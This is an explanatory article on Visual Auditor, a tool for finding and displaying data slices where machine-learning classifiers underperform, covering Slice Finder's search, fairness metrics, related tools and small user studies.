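# Visual Auditor: a tool from Polo Chau's group for finding and summarizing model biases

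## How groups that a model fails were found before Visual Auditor, 2019 to 2021

Visual Auditor is an open-source visualization tool that shows data scientists the groups of people or records on which a machine-learning model performs worst. *VISUAL AUDITOR* (Munechika, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the tool, which Polo Chau's research group at Georgia Tech developed with the company Fiddler AI.

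Data scientists commonly judge a classifier by its average score over a whole test set, in which a small group has little weight. A model that classifies 95% of the records correctly in nine-tenths of a dataset, and 50% in the remaining tenth, still has an overall accuracy of 90.5%. *FAIRVIS* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of *Gender Shades*, a study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify gender from photographs of faces. Overall accuracy was around 90%, but it was nearly 100% for lighter-skinned men and as low as 65% for darker-skinned women.

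Sex and skin color each made some difference in that study, but the widest gaps appeared only when the researchers combined them. Researchers use the term intersectional bias for bias that appears in groups defined by several features together. Checking one feature at a time can miss it. In a toy example by Cabrera's team, a classifier's accuracy is between 66.6% and 72.2% for every group defined by a single feature, but as low as 40% for a group defined by a combination of features.

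Computing the score separately for each group would expose such failures, but there are too many groups. A slice is a subset of the data defined by one or more feature values, such as "sex = male and education = doctorate". Ten features with five values each yield 50 slices of one feature, 1,125 of two and 15,000 of three. Users of early tools had to choose which slices to examine. One such tool, MLCube, which Minsuk Kahng, Dezhi Fang and Chau published in 2016, compared a model's accuracy across slices defined by at most two features.

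### How Slice Finder tests and searches

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, used a search program called Slice Finder to make that choice. They also presented the program at a database conference in 2019. The user supplies a trained model and a labeled dataset, and the program returns a short list of large, easily described slices on which the model performs clearly worse than on the rest of the data.

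Its usual measure of error is log loss, which is the average, over all records, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. Lower is better. A perfect model has a log loss of 0, and one that answers "50%" every time has 0.693. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. The loss on a record is 0.92 if the model gave the true answer a probability of 40%, and 4.61 if it gave 1%.

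Slice Finder compares each slice with all the records outside it, called its counterpart. In one example, Chung and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Slice | Records | Log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Sex = male | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
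| Sex = female | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Occupation = professional specialty | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Education = high-school graduate | 9,800 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Education = bachelor's | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Education = master's | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Education = doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The overall loss of 0.35 conceals a wide difference between men and women, and a steady rise with education from high school to the doctorate. The last column measures how large each gap is in relation to the ordinary variation among individuals:

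effect size = √2 × (L₁ − L₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here L₁ and L₂ are the average losses in the slice and in its counterpart, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the individual losses. An effect size of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large and 1.3 very large, so every effect size in the table is below medium.

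The choice of counterpart affects the ranking. People in professional occupations have a higher loss than men, 0.45 against 0.41, but a smaller effect size. Men are compared with women, whose loss is 0.22, while professionals are compared with everyone else, whose average loss works out to about 0.33.

A gap can be large in the data at hand and still be an accident of who happens to be in it. To check for this the program uses Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages that tolerates unequal group sizes and unequal variances:

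t = (L₁ − L₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The new symbols, n₁ and n₂, are the numbers of records. If losses vary as much among people with doctorates as among everyone else, the figures in the table give a t of about 6.6 for that slice, far beyond what chance would produce. The same gap in a slice of ten people would give a t of about 1, which chance would exceed roughly one time in six. Slice Finder flags a slice as problematic only if its t is significant and its effect size is at or above a threshold T that the user sets.

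Before the search, the program cuts numeric features such as age into ranges and pools the rarer values of features that have very many. It then works through the slices level by level:

1. It forms every slice of a single feature value and computes the effect sizes.
2. It sets aside the slices below T and puts the others in a queue, the largest first.
3. It takes slices from the queue one at a time and applies the significance test. A slice that passes goes on the list of results, and one that fails joins those set aside.
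4. If the list is still shorter than the user asked for, it adds one more feature value to the slices it set aside and repeats the procedure with these narrower slices.

The slices form a lattice, in which "male and doctorate" sits below both "male" and "doctorate", so a search can reach it from either. Chung and colleagues also built a variant that grows a decision tree. The tree divides the data into parts that do not overlap, so it can find at most one of two problematic slices that share records.

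Testing many slices produces false alarms. At a 5% risk per test, eight tests of harmless slices produce at least one false alarm 34% of the time, and a search may run thousands of tests. The usual corrections, Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg, require the number of tests in advance or become very strict as it grows. Slice Finder instead uses alpha-investing, which starts with a budget of tolerated error, spends from it on each test, and adds some back whenever a test finds a significant result. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries, divided by the expected number of all discoveries, at or below a level that the user chooses. Slice Finder spends the whole budget on each test, so the order of the tests matters. It tests large slices first because they are the most likely to pass.

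The researchers tested the search by planting problem slices in the data. They chose slices at random, flipped each label in them with a probability of 50%, and checked which slices each method returned. Lattice search recovered the planted slices more accurately than the decision tree did, and a baseline that clustered similar records did much worse than either on the synthetic data. For simplicity, these trials treated every slice as statistically significant, so they did not test the control of false alarms. In a separate comparison on census data, alpha-investing was slightly more accurate than the two usual corrections.

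### Why a flagged slice stays whole

The search divides only the slices that it has not flagged. It also discards any narrower slice that lies wholly inside a flagged one, even if it reached that slice by dividing an unflagged one. One sentence in the paper's prose describes dividing the flagged slices instead, but the pseudocode, the worked example and the formal definition all contradict it. In the worked example, which has three features, A, B and C, only the slice "A = a₁" passes both tests at the first level. The search adds it to the results, and the next level contains only combinations of B and C.

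The census table shows how this can make the program miss groups when T is 0.2. Men have an effect size of 0.28, and with 20,000 men and 10,000 women the gap is certain to be significant. The program therefore lists "Sex = male" and stops dividing that slice, which holds two-thirds of the records. If the model had a loss of 0.80 for men in one occupation, the program would never report them as a group. It could still report women in professional occupations, since neither "female" nor "professional specialty" reaches the threshold. If the user raised T to 0.3, the slice of men would fall below the threshold, and the program would divide it further.

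Chung and colleagues justify the rule by readability: a slice inside a flagged one is smaller and takes more conditions to describe. This is reasonable for producing a short list of large problems, but the rule is poorly suited to finding intersectional bias. In their lattice search of the census data, the top five slices are each defined by a single feature: married people (14,065 records, effect size 0.58), husbands, wives, and two groups that each share an exact amount of capital gain and have fewer than 100 records. In timing runs on the same data, the search moved to the next level only when the researchers asked for 70 or more slices.

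Two papers at the same database conference in 2021 criticized the rule. In *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis point out that the error rate of a group does not limit the error rates of the smaller groups inside it. They built an artificial dataset of 50,000 records with ten yes-or-no features and made a classifier fail wherever the first three features were all 0 or all 1. Slice Finder returned the six two-feature slices that contain these two groups and stopped before reaching the groups themselves. It found them once the experimenters raised the threshold to 1.65, well above what Cohen would call very large. A user who did not already know the answer would have little reason to set it so high. The paper's own program, DivExplorer, examines every slice above a minimum size and found both groups directly.

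Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, likewise warn that the rule "might hide the most interesting slices with large errors". They replace the two tests with a single score:

score = w × (average error in slice / average error overall − 1) − (1 − w) × (all records / records in slice − 1)

The user chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, and the program finds exactly which slices score highest. It can safely skip branches of the lattice because a slice can never have more records or more total error than the broader slices above it. The score still trades size against error, so small groups can score very low. With w at 0.95, the men in the census table would score 0.14 and the people with doctorates −3.1, although the model does much worse on the people with doctorates.

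### What a performance gap implies about fairness

Chung and colleagues also propose using Slice Finder to look for unfairness. When a flagged slice involves a sensitive feature such as sex, they treat it as a signal of discrimination. They base this on equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as the prediction being independent of the group, given the true outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means the model must answer yes equally often in every group, both among people whose true answer is yes (equal true positive rates) and among people whose true answer is no (equal false positive rates).

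The argument is that a slice with higher loss has lower accuracy, and that a difference in accuracy must come from a difference in these rates. But accuracy also depends on the share p of people in the group whose true answer is yes:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

A model can satisfy equalized odds exactly and still differ in accuracy between two groups. Suppose its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.6 and its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.1 in both. If 30% of the first group are positives, accuracy there is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 10% of the second group are positives, accuracy there is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.87, six points higher. The paper overlooks this partly because it equates the false positive rate with 1 − TPR, which is actually the false negative rate. With that substitution, the share of positives, p, cancels out of the accuracy formula. *Equality of Opportunity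 in Supervised Learning* itself loosely remarks that the criterion makes accuracy equally high in all groups, which the same example refutes. Equal accuracy follows from equalized odds only where the groups have the same share of positives.

Equal accuracy does not prove equalized odds either. If half the people in each of two groups are positives, a model with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in the first group, and 0.7 and 0.1 in the second, is 80% accurate in both. But it wrongly labels negatives as positive three times as often in the first group as in the second.

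Log loss can differ even when accuracy does not. A model that gives every true answer a probability of 60% and one that gives it 90% are both always right, but their losses are 0.51 and 0.11. Log loss also depends on the base rate. If a model assigns everyone in a group that group's share of positives as their probability, its loss is 0.61 where the share is 30% and 0.33 where it is 10%.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) extended this point to the best possible predictor in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They analyzed several assumptions about how groups differ, and optimal prediction did not guarantee equal performance under any of them. In one setting, which matches the arithmetic above, the groups differ in how common the outcome is, but people with the same outcome have the same mix of features whatever their group.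 A model without access to group membership then satisfies equalized odds, but its average performance can still differ between groups.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a further comparison, in which an analyst reweights the whole population to match the group's distribution of features and then checks whether a gap remains. On US survey data, this explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups for a model predicting income above $50,000 than for one predicting enrollment in public health insurance. They note that the method can fail to distinguish a badly fitted model from a hard prediction problem, and that unrepresentative data can invalidate it. A flagged slice is therefore a reason to investigate the labels, the amount of training data and the features available for that group, but it does not establish that the model treats the group unfairly.

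### FairVis and the choice of measure

FairVis, the 2019 tool from Chau's group, lets users choose how to measure a model's failures. Cabrera and colleagues left this choice to users because, when groups have different shares of positives, it is mathematically impossible in general for a model to satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once, so someone has to decide which kind of error matters most.

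The user begins with a sidebar of histograms, one for each feature. Ticking "race" and "sex" creates a subgroup for every combination of the two, and ticking particular values creates a single subgroup. Each subgroup then appears as a mark on parallel scales, one per measure, next to the average for the whole dataset. The ten available measures include accuracy, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct), recall (another name for the true positive rate) and the false positive rate. The user can pin one subgroup and compare it in detail with another, including their shares of true positives.

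For users who do not know where to look, FairVis suggests subgroups by k-means clustering, a method that sorts records into a chosen number of clusters, here called K, by similarity. A small K gives large, loose clusters and a large K gives small, tight ones. Since nobody defined these clusters by a rule, the program has to describe them afterwards. For each feature it computes the entropy within the cluster:

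entropy = −Σ (share of value v) × log (share of value v)

The sum runs over the feature's values. Entropy is 0 when all the records share one value, and rises as the values spread out. A cluster that is 99% male has an entropy near 0 for sex, so "male" appears near the top of its description. The user can sort the clusters by any measure and hide the small ones. FairVis also finds subgroups similar to a chosen one, so the user can see whether changing one or two features affects the model's performance.

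The first example uses data on COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest within two years whom the program had rated above low risk. It was 43% for African-American men and about 29% overall. Accuracy was very close for African-American and Caucasian men, so a search by accuracy alone would have missed the higher false positive rate. Almost 60% of the African-American men in the data had a new arrest, compared with just over 40% of the Caucasian men. One of the suggested clusters, which the authors had not set out to examine, contained 249 people, mostly Caucasian women facing felony charges, and had a false positive rate of 39%.

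In the second example, a neural network predicts income from census data with an overall accuracy of 85%. Accuracy is almost ten points higher for women than for men, but precision and recall are higher for men, so which sex the model serves worse depends on the measure. Sorting the suggested clusters by accuracy reveals a group of mostly married women for whom accuracy is only about 71%. This is intersectional bias in the strict sense, because accuracy is higher for women overall but among the lowest of any group for these women.

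Both examples follow an imaginary data scientist, and the paper reports no trial with users. Cabrera and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the suggested clusters match the groups that people find important. They may not, because clustering doesn't use the model's errors. When Chung and colleagues ran k-means on their own data as a baseline, the average effect size of the clusters was around 0. Sorting the clusters by a chosen measure helps FairVis's users skip the uninformative ones, but a description like "mostly married women" still isn't a rule that anyone can apply to new records.

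Slice Finder's slices are such rules. Munechika and colleagues chose Slice Finder to search for slices in Visual Auditor, limited the slices to two features to keep them readable, and focused their own work on displaying the results.

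## How Visual Auditor finds, displays and filters slices, 2021 to 2022

Georgia Tech and Fiddler AI began developing Visual Auditor in August 2021. Fiddler makes software for monitoring machine-learning models, and its researchers had already worked on intersectional bias. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) proposes a simple way to measure it. The analyst picks a fairness measure, computes it for every combination of protected attributes such as race and gender, and divides the lowest value by the highest. A ratio of 1 means the model treats all the groups alike by that measure.

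Ghosh and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts whether law students pass the bar exam. Its false negative rate, the share of successful candidates whom it wrongly predicted to fail, was 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men. For Black women it was 3.9%, higher than for white, Asian or Hispanic men. The lowest rate was 0.2%, for Asian women, and the highest was 6.5%, for Black men, which gives a ratio of about 0.04. Fiddler added some of these measures to its monitoring product, according to its *Measuring Intersectional Fairness*.

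The ratio covers only the attributes that the analyst names. Munechika and colleagues saw the same limitation in Audit AI, Google's What-If Tool, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They wrote that users of these toolkits must specify the protected attributes and the privileged and unprivileged groups before comparing groups, so a group that nobody suspects goes unexamined. FairVis could already suggest groups that users had not specified, but these were clusters rather than groups defined by rules.

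From their work with Fiddler's staff and a review of the literature, the developers settled on four design goals:

1. Summarize the problematic slices visually, since a search can return anything from a few slices to over a hundred.
2. Let users narrow the display to the slices that interest them, for example by feature or size.
3. Show how slices relate to one another, and let users compare them with slices on which the model does well.
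4. Run inside computational notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write code and see its output.

Two data scientists at Fiddler commented on successive versions of the design.

### The limit of two features

Restricting Slice Finder to slices defined by at most two features removes most of the possible slices. A dataset of 14 features with ten values each has 9,240 slices within that limit, 140 with one feature and 9,100 with two. It has another 364,000 with three.

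The three-feature slices are also much smaller. In a dataset of 30,000 records, about the size of the census data, the average slice would hold 3,000 records if defined by one feature, 300 if defined by two and 30 if defined by three. A loss averaged over 30 people is unreliable, and three conditions take longer to read than two, so the limit sensibly keeps the display short.

The two-feature limit makes some intersectional bias impossible to isolate. Slice Finder found both three-feature groups in the artificial dataset of Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis once the threshold was high enough, but Visual Auditor can't find them at any threshold. At best it can show the two-feature slices around them, which also contain records that the classifier handles well. Munechika and colleagues planned to support more than two features in future work.

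A display may also contain no intersections, because Slice Finder does not divide slices it has flagged. With the settings Chung and colleagues used in their timing runs on the census data, a user who asked for 20 slices would see 20 groups defined by one feature each. The Visual Auditor paper does not give the tool's default threshold or mention any change to Slice Finder's rule.

Munechika and colleagues also describe Slice Finder as ranking slices by effect size. Chung and colleagues instead define the ranking by fewest conditions, then by largest slice, and use effect size only to break remaining ties. If the search stops at a requested number of slices, it may therefore leave out slices with larger effect sizes than any on the screen.

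### Position, color and size in the Force Layout

The Force Layout, the tool's main view, draws each slice as a dot on a grid. The features in a slice's definition determine where its dot goes, so slices that combine education and occupation gather in one area, and slices that combine education and sex in another. A crowded area suggests that the model performs poorly on that combination of features, though crowding also depends on how many values the features have. Two features with ten values each can produce 100 slices, while two yes-or-no features can produce only four.

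By default, a dot's color represents the percentage difference between the slice's log loss and the model's overall log loss. Darker means worse. The census figures from Chung and colleagues, where the overall loss is 0.35, show how this differs from the effect size that the search uses:

| Slice | Records | Log loss | Gap from overall loss (color) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education = doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | +60% | 0.33 |
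| Education = master's | 1,600 | 0.49 | +40% | 0.23 |
| Occupation = professional specialty | 4,000 | 0.45 | +29% | 0.18 |
| Education = bachelor's | 5,000 | 0.44 | +26% | 0.17 |
| Sex = male | 20,000 | 0.41 | +17% | 0.28 |

People in professional specialties would get a darker dot than men, although their effect size is smaller. At a threshold of 0.2, neither they nor people with bachelor's degrees would get a dot. Men would then have the palest of the three remaining dots but the second-largest effect size.

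Most of the discrepancy comes from the choice of comparison. The effect size compares a slice with the records outside it, while the color compares it with the whole dataset, which includes the slice itself. If a slice makes up a share f of the data, then

L₁ − L = (1 − f) × (L₁ − L₂)

where L₁ is the average loss in the slice, L₂ the average loss outside it and L the overall loss. Men are two-thirds of the census records, so their gap from the overall loss is only a third of the gap between men and women. People with doctorates are about 1% of the records, and their gap shrinks by only about 1%. The default color therefore makes a problem that affects most of the data look mild.

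The size of a dot represents the number of records on a logarithmic scale. The table has 50 times as many men (20,000) as people with doctorates (400). On a linear scale, the dot for men would be 50 times as large, and the dot for people with doctorates would be hard to see. The base-10 logarithms of the two counts are about 4.3 and 2.6, so dots sized in proportion to them would differ by a factor of only 1.65. The tool also standardizes the sizes, which can change that factor on the screen, but equal ratios still produce equal increases in size. For example, a dot grows as much from 400 records to 4,000 as from 2,000 to 20,000.

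This keeps small groups visible, which matters in an audit for bias, but it hides how many people each problem affects. Together, the 20,000 men have about 1,200 more units of loss than they would at the overall average (20,000 × 0.06), while the 400 people with doctorates have 84 more (400 × 0.21). The men are therefore the better place to start for someone who wants to improve the model's average score. On the screen, however, the dot for doctorates is the darkest and isn't much smaller than the dot for men. Users can hover over a dot to read the details of its slice and can assign other measures to color and size.

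### What the filters can and cannot show

The controls are in a sidebar called Slice Settings. Two menus set what color and size represent. Munechika and colleagues suggest replacing log loss with balanced accuracy, which they call a fairness metric. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of actual negatives that the model labels correctly).

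Unlike ordinary accuracy, balanced accuracy does not depend on how common the positives are in a group. But two groups can have the same balanced accuracy and still violate equalized odds, because a higher true positive rate can offset a higher false positive rate. A user has to see the two rates separately to check equalized odds, as in FairVis.

Another pair of controls lets the user sort the slices by a measure and keep only the top k, setting k with a slider. The choice of measure affects which slices remain. Sorting the five census slices by log loss puts people with doctorates first and men last, and sorting them by number of records exactly reverses that order.

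Another slider hides slices below a minimum size. A minimum of 100 would remove the two small capital-gain groups from Slice Finder's top five census slices. A minimum of 500 would also remove people with doctorates, the group with the highest loss in the table.

Checkboxes limit the display to slices whose definitions include chosen features, such as race or sex. Auditors can therefore focus on legally protected attributes after the search, whereas the older toolkits required them to choose beforehand. The checkboxes filter only the slices the search has already found, so the display may still show men as a single dot even if the model does far worse for men in one occupation.

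Filtering can also weaken the protection against false discoveries. Slice Finder limits their expected proportion in its whole list, but the limit does not apply to a part that a user selects. If five slices in a list of 100 are false discoveries, a user who keeps only the ten smallest slices might keep all five.

### Slices that share records, and slices the model handles well

Two slices can have similar definitions but no members in common. The Force Layout places people with bachelor's degrees near people with doctorates because education defines both groups, but nobody is in both. Slices defined by different features can also share members. Married people and husbands were both among the top slices in the census data, and the husbands are also in the slice of married people. The Force Layout places these slices apart because the dataset records marital status and family relationship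 as separate features, so a user could mistake one problem for two.

The Graph Layout addresses this by drawing a line, or edge, between slices that share many records. The more records they share, the thicker the edge and the more strongly it pulls the two dots together, so overlapping slices form clusters. One slider adjusts the strength of the pull, and setting it to zero restores the Force Layout's arrangement. Another sets the minimum number of shared records for an edge to appear. Munechika and colleagues intended the clusters to help users find a broader group behind several flagged slices, so that one correction to the model might improve all of them.

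Counting shared records favors large slices. If sex and education were unrelated in the census data, men and people with bachelor's degrees would still share about 3,300 records, because two-thirds of the people are men. The slice of people with doctorates has only 400 records, so with the minimum overlap set to 500 it would lose all its edges, even one to a slice that contained everyone in it. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller slice would correct this. The overlap between men and people with bachelor's degrees would be 67%, as expected by chance, while the overlap between the doctorate slice and a slice that contained it would be 100%. The developers listed the Graph Layout's readability as something they wanted to improve.

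A switch in the sidebar replaces the problematic slices with overperforming ones, on which the model does better than overall. Darker dots then indicate better performance. The overperforming slices are meant for comparison. If the model does well on one group and badly on a similar one, the difference between the groups may help explain the failure. For example, an analyst might find that the first group has far more training data.

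Munechika and colleagues write that the program computes these slices automatically while searching for problematic ones, but they do not give the rule. Chung and colleagues designed Slice Finder to look only for slices with a higher loss than the rest of the data, so Visual Auditor needed an additional rule. The simplest would be to keep slices whose effect size is at or below −T, where T is the usual threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, this would select women in the census data, whose effect size is −0.29.

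For a feature with two values, such as gender, the switch adds little, because if the model underperforms on men, it must overperform on women. The model can also overperform on a group for reasons other than bias, such as the outcome being rare in that group.

### How much it adds to Slice Finder's own interface

Munechika and colleagues justify Visual Auditor partly by saying that Slice Finder's interface "only presents the textual outputs of the algorithm in a table", but the interface described in Chung and colleagues' extended paper also has a scatter plot. The plot fills the left half of the screen and shows each slice as a dot, positioned by its number of records and its effect size. Hovering over a dot shows the slice's definition, size, effect size and loss. The right half is a table that users can sort by any column, and selecting slices in either half highlights them in the other.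 Sliders change the number of slices and the effect size threshold.

The older interface is better in some respects. It shows size and effect size as positions along an axis, which people judge more accurately than areas or shades of color. Its threshold slider also controls the search. Lowering the threshold makes the program look again through the slices it has already examined, and raising it makes the program continue searching if it needs more slices. Someone who saw "Sex = male" in the results could use the slider to look for narrower groups of men.

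Visual Auditor improves on an existing interactive display, mainly by adding information about how slices relate to each other. A scatter plot of size against effect size can place two slices side by side even if they share no features or records. The Force Layout shows which features recur among the problematic slices, and the Graph Layout shows which slices largely contain the same people. Visual Auditor also adds filters by feature and a view of overperforming slices. These additions help a user facing a hundred slices.

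### The release and its use in notebooks

Munechika and colleagues presented the tool at the IEEE VIS conference on October 19, 2022. They wrote the interface in JavaScript, using D3.js for the graphics and React for the controls, and released versions for web browsers and notebooks. The notebook version is available from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where it is listed as version 0.1.0. The MIT License allows anyone to use and modify the code, including commercially. Three demonstration notebooks cover the census data, a German dataset on credit risk and a dataset on customer churn (customers leaving a company).

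The notebook version follows the same research group's general method for turning web-based visualizations into notebook tools. *NOVA* (Wang, Munechika and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and lists Visual Auditor among its examples. The developer packs the whole interface into one HTML file, writes a short Python function that displays the file in the notebook and sends data to it, and publishes the result on PyPI. The interface runs in the user's browser and needs no separate server. Users can install Visual Auditor with one command, then compute the slices and open the display with a few lines of code.

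Under this recipe, data travels only from the notebook to the display. Wang and colleagues accepted this restriction for compatibility, since two-way communication worked in Jupyter's own notebooks but other platforms did not support it, for security reasons. The display therefore receives slices that Python code in the notebook has already computed, and it cannot request a new search. To change the effect size threshold, the user has to rerun the code, whereas Slice Finder's interface has a slider for this.

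Visual Auditor's display also cannot send anything back to the notebook. In *SuperNOVA*, Wang, Munechika and colleagues (2023) reviewed 163 interactive visualization tools for notebooks and used Visual Auditor to illustrate one-way communication, the most common arrangement. They contrast it with PyDeck, a mapping tool that stores the user's selections as a variable for later code. To examine the records in a troubling slice, a Visual Auditor user has to type the slice's definition into a new cell. This is a small inconvenience, since a slice has at most two conditions and usually takes one line of code to define.

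One-way communication also has advantages. Wang and colleagues warn that data scientists already struggle to track what each cell has changed, and that a visualization that alters the notebook can add to the confusion. In an earlier study, some participants found it "annoying" when such a tool inserted content into their notebooks. The review also found that tools compatible with more notebook platforms had more paper citations and more stars on GitHub, which developers use to mark projects they like. This correlation may arise because popular tools attract the effort needed to support more platforms.

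## The 2022 user study and later tests of slice tools with people

Munechika and colleagues tested Visual Auditor with four data scientists and engineers from Fiddler, none of whom had commented on the earlier designs. All four gave themselves the highest rating for familiarity with machine learning and data science, and all used computational notebooks daily or very frequently. They received no payment.

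Each participant met the researchers on Zoom for an hour. After a background survey and a short tutorial, participants chose either the census data on income or the German data on credit risk. They then opened a prepared Jupyter notebook and explored the problematic slices while thinking aloud. The researchers recorded the screen and answered questions about the tool. At the end, participants rated their agreement with seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

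| Statement about the tool | Mean rating | Sum of the four ratings (maximum 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 5.75 | 23 |
| Easy to use | 5.50 | 22 |
| Enjoyable to use | 6.75 | 27 |
| Would use in the future | 6.75 | 27 |
| Helps you understand model bias | 6.75 | 27 |
| Helps you audit your model for performance | 6.50 | 26 |
| Helps you mitigate bias in your model | 6.25 | 25 |

A mean of 6.75 indicates that three people answered 7 and one answered 6. One person answering one point higher would raise a mean of 5.50 to 5.75, so the order of neighboring scores means little. The two lowest scores both concern ease, which suggests that participants liked the tool somewhat more than they found it easy.

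One participant most valued seeing the size and performance of all the slices at once, saying, "My eye was immediately drawn to underperforming slices with a large sample size." Several singled out the filters for the top slices and for minimum size. Another used the Graph Layout as the developers had intended, to look for a broader group behind several problematic slices. A participant who specialized in intersectional fairness wanted to use the tool at work.

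### What four ratings can support

A small study like this is a sensible early check for a short paper about a new interface. The participants resembled the intended users and worked in a notebook, as they would in their jobs. Four people are also enough to expose serious design faults. If a fault affects half of all users, there is a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) that at least one of four people will encounter it. For a fault that affects one user in ten, the chance is only 34%.

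The study's design can't support Munechika and colleagues' conclusion that it "has shown that VISUAL AUDITOR is effective at summarizing and analyzing model bias". The participants worked for the company that co-developed the tool, which may have made them generous. They used no other tool for comparison, so they might have learned just as much from a sortable table of the same slices. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's conclusions about the model were correct, and nobody used the findings to improve a model.

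The score of 6.25 for mitigating bias is the hardest to interpret, because Visual Auditor has no feature that corrects a model or identifies the cause of a failure. The developers listed such features as future work. They noted that a bias may come from too little training data, social biases in the data or an overly simple model, and they wanted a tool that identifies the best remedy. Participants may have meant that knowing where a model fails is a useful first step, which is reasonable, but the study did not test whether that knowledge led them to a remedy.

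Questionnaires remain a common way to evaluate such tools. *CLEAR* (2025), which presents a tool for analyzing language model errors, surveyed 12 people, mostly application developers, about how useful the tool was and how it compared with their current approach.

Comparing interfaces can reveal effects that users would not report in a questionnaire. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (2020), Law, Malik and colleagues asked 16 people to audit fictional models that rated employees' performance. Each participant used two prototypes. One listed only the performance measures that a statistical test had flagged as possible biases, though clicking a group revealed the rest. The other showed every measure and highlighted the flagged ones. Participants often wanted to investigate unflagged measures, but they considered them less when using the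 list.

Like the list, Visual Auditor leaves out some groups, since a group that misses Slice Finder's threshold gets no dot among the problematic slices. Law and colleagues recommend a list when there are many measures and completeness matters little, and highlighting when there are few measures and completeness matters. An audit for intersectional bias must cover many groups and be thorough, a combination they describe as under-examined.

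### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice

Slice tools rest on the assumption that a person who examines a slice will correctly understand where the model fails. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on images. Ángel Alexander Cabrera had earlier led the work on FairVis.

The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, then ran two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, which group similar images while taking the model's errors into account. As a baseline, the researchers also made slices by drawing misclassified images at random. They used four slices from each of the three methods for each of five objects, such as giraffes and broccoli, for a total of 60.

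Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning or computer vision each examined 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, a student saw 20 images, described a group on which the model underperformed, marked the images that fitted the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. The students wrote 180 descriptions in total, three for each slice.

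To check a description, the researchers collected images that matched it, whether or not they were in the slice, and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on images of the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 descriptions.

Of these, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Yet students found the slices from both algorithms significantly easier to describe than the random errors. They also matched about 13 of the 20 images to their descriptions, compared with about 9 for the random errors. PlaneSpot therefore made the task feel easier without clearly making the answers more accurate. This is a reason for caution about Visual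 Auditor's ratings, which also measure how a tool feels to use.

A description that matched most of the images in a slice was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms, which look for errors, can pick an unrepresentative sample of a group. Suppose a model misses the stop sign in 20 of 100 snowy photographs, and a slice consists of those 20. People would describe the slice as "stop signs in snow", but the model is right on 80% of such photographs.

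Students also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 slices from the two algorithms, and for 12 slices, all three descriptions differed.

These results apply only partly to Visual Auditor. Johnson and colleagues excluded methods that need group annotations, and cited Slice Finder as an example. Visual Auditor displays the definition of each slice, so users do not have to guess what its members have in common. A slice such as "sex = male and education = doctorate" contains every matching record in the dataset, including those the model classified correctly. Its average loss therefore describes the whole group in the data, which avoids the problem with the snowy photographs.

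Users can still misinterpret why the model fails. Two people who read "sex = male" may disagree about whether the cause is sex itself, the occupations men hold or the quality of the labels. Johnson and colleagues warn that a team acting on a wrong hypothesis may waste effort or make the model worse for other groups.

Their method would also suit Visual Auditor. Researchers could make a model fail on a known group, give some people Visual Auditor and others a plain table, and count how many people with each tool identify the group.

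### Divisi and the limits it removes

At the CHI conference in 2025, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025), in *Divisi*, presented a notebook tool that also finds slices defined by rules, which they call subgroups. A dataset with 100 yes-or-no features has over 1.3 million possible rules of up to three features. To avoid checking them all, Divisi searches outward from individual records:

1. It draws a random sample of records, 100 by default. The user can restrict the sample, for example to records that the model got wrong.
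2. For each sampled record, it scores every single-feature rule that the record satisfies.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring rules, 50 by default for each ranking criterion, and extends each with another feature value of the same record.
4. It discards rules that cover too few records, by default under 1% of the data, and repeats the extension until the rules reach the maximum length, by default three features.

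The search can find a group only if the sample includes at least one of its members. With 100 random records, the chance is 63% for a group that makes up 1% of the data and 99% for one that makes up 5%. Sampling only the model's errors improves the odds for groups with above-average error rates. If the 1% group accounts for 4% of all errors, its chance rises to 98%. The size of the dataset doesn't affect these figures.

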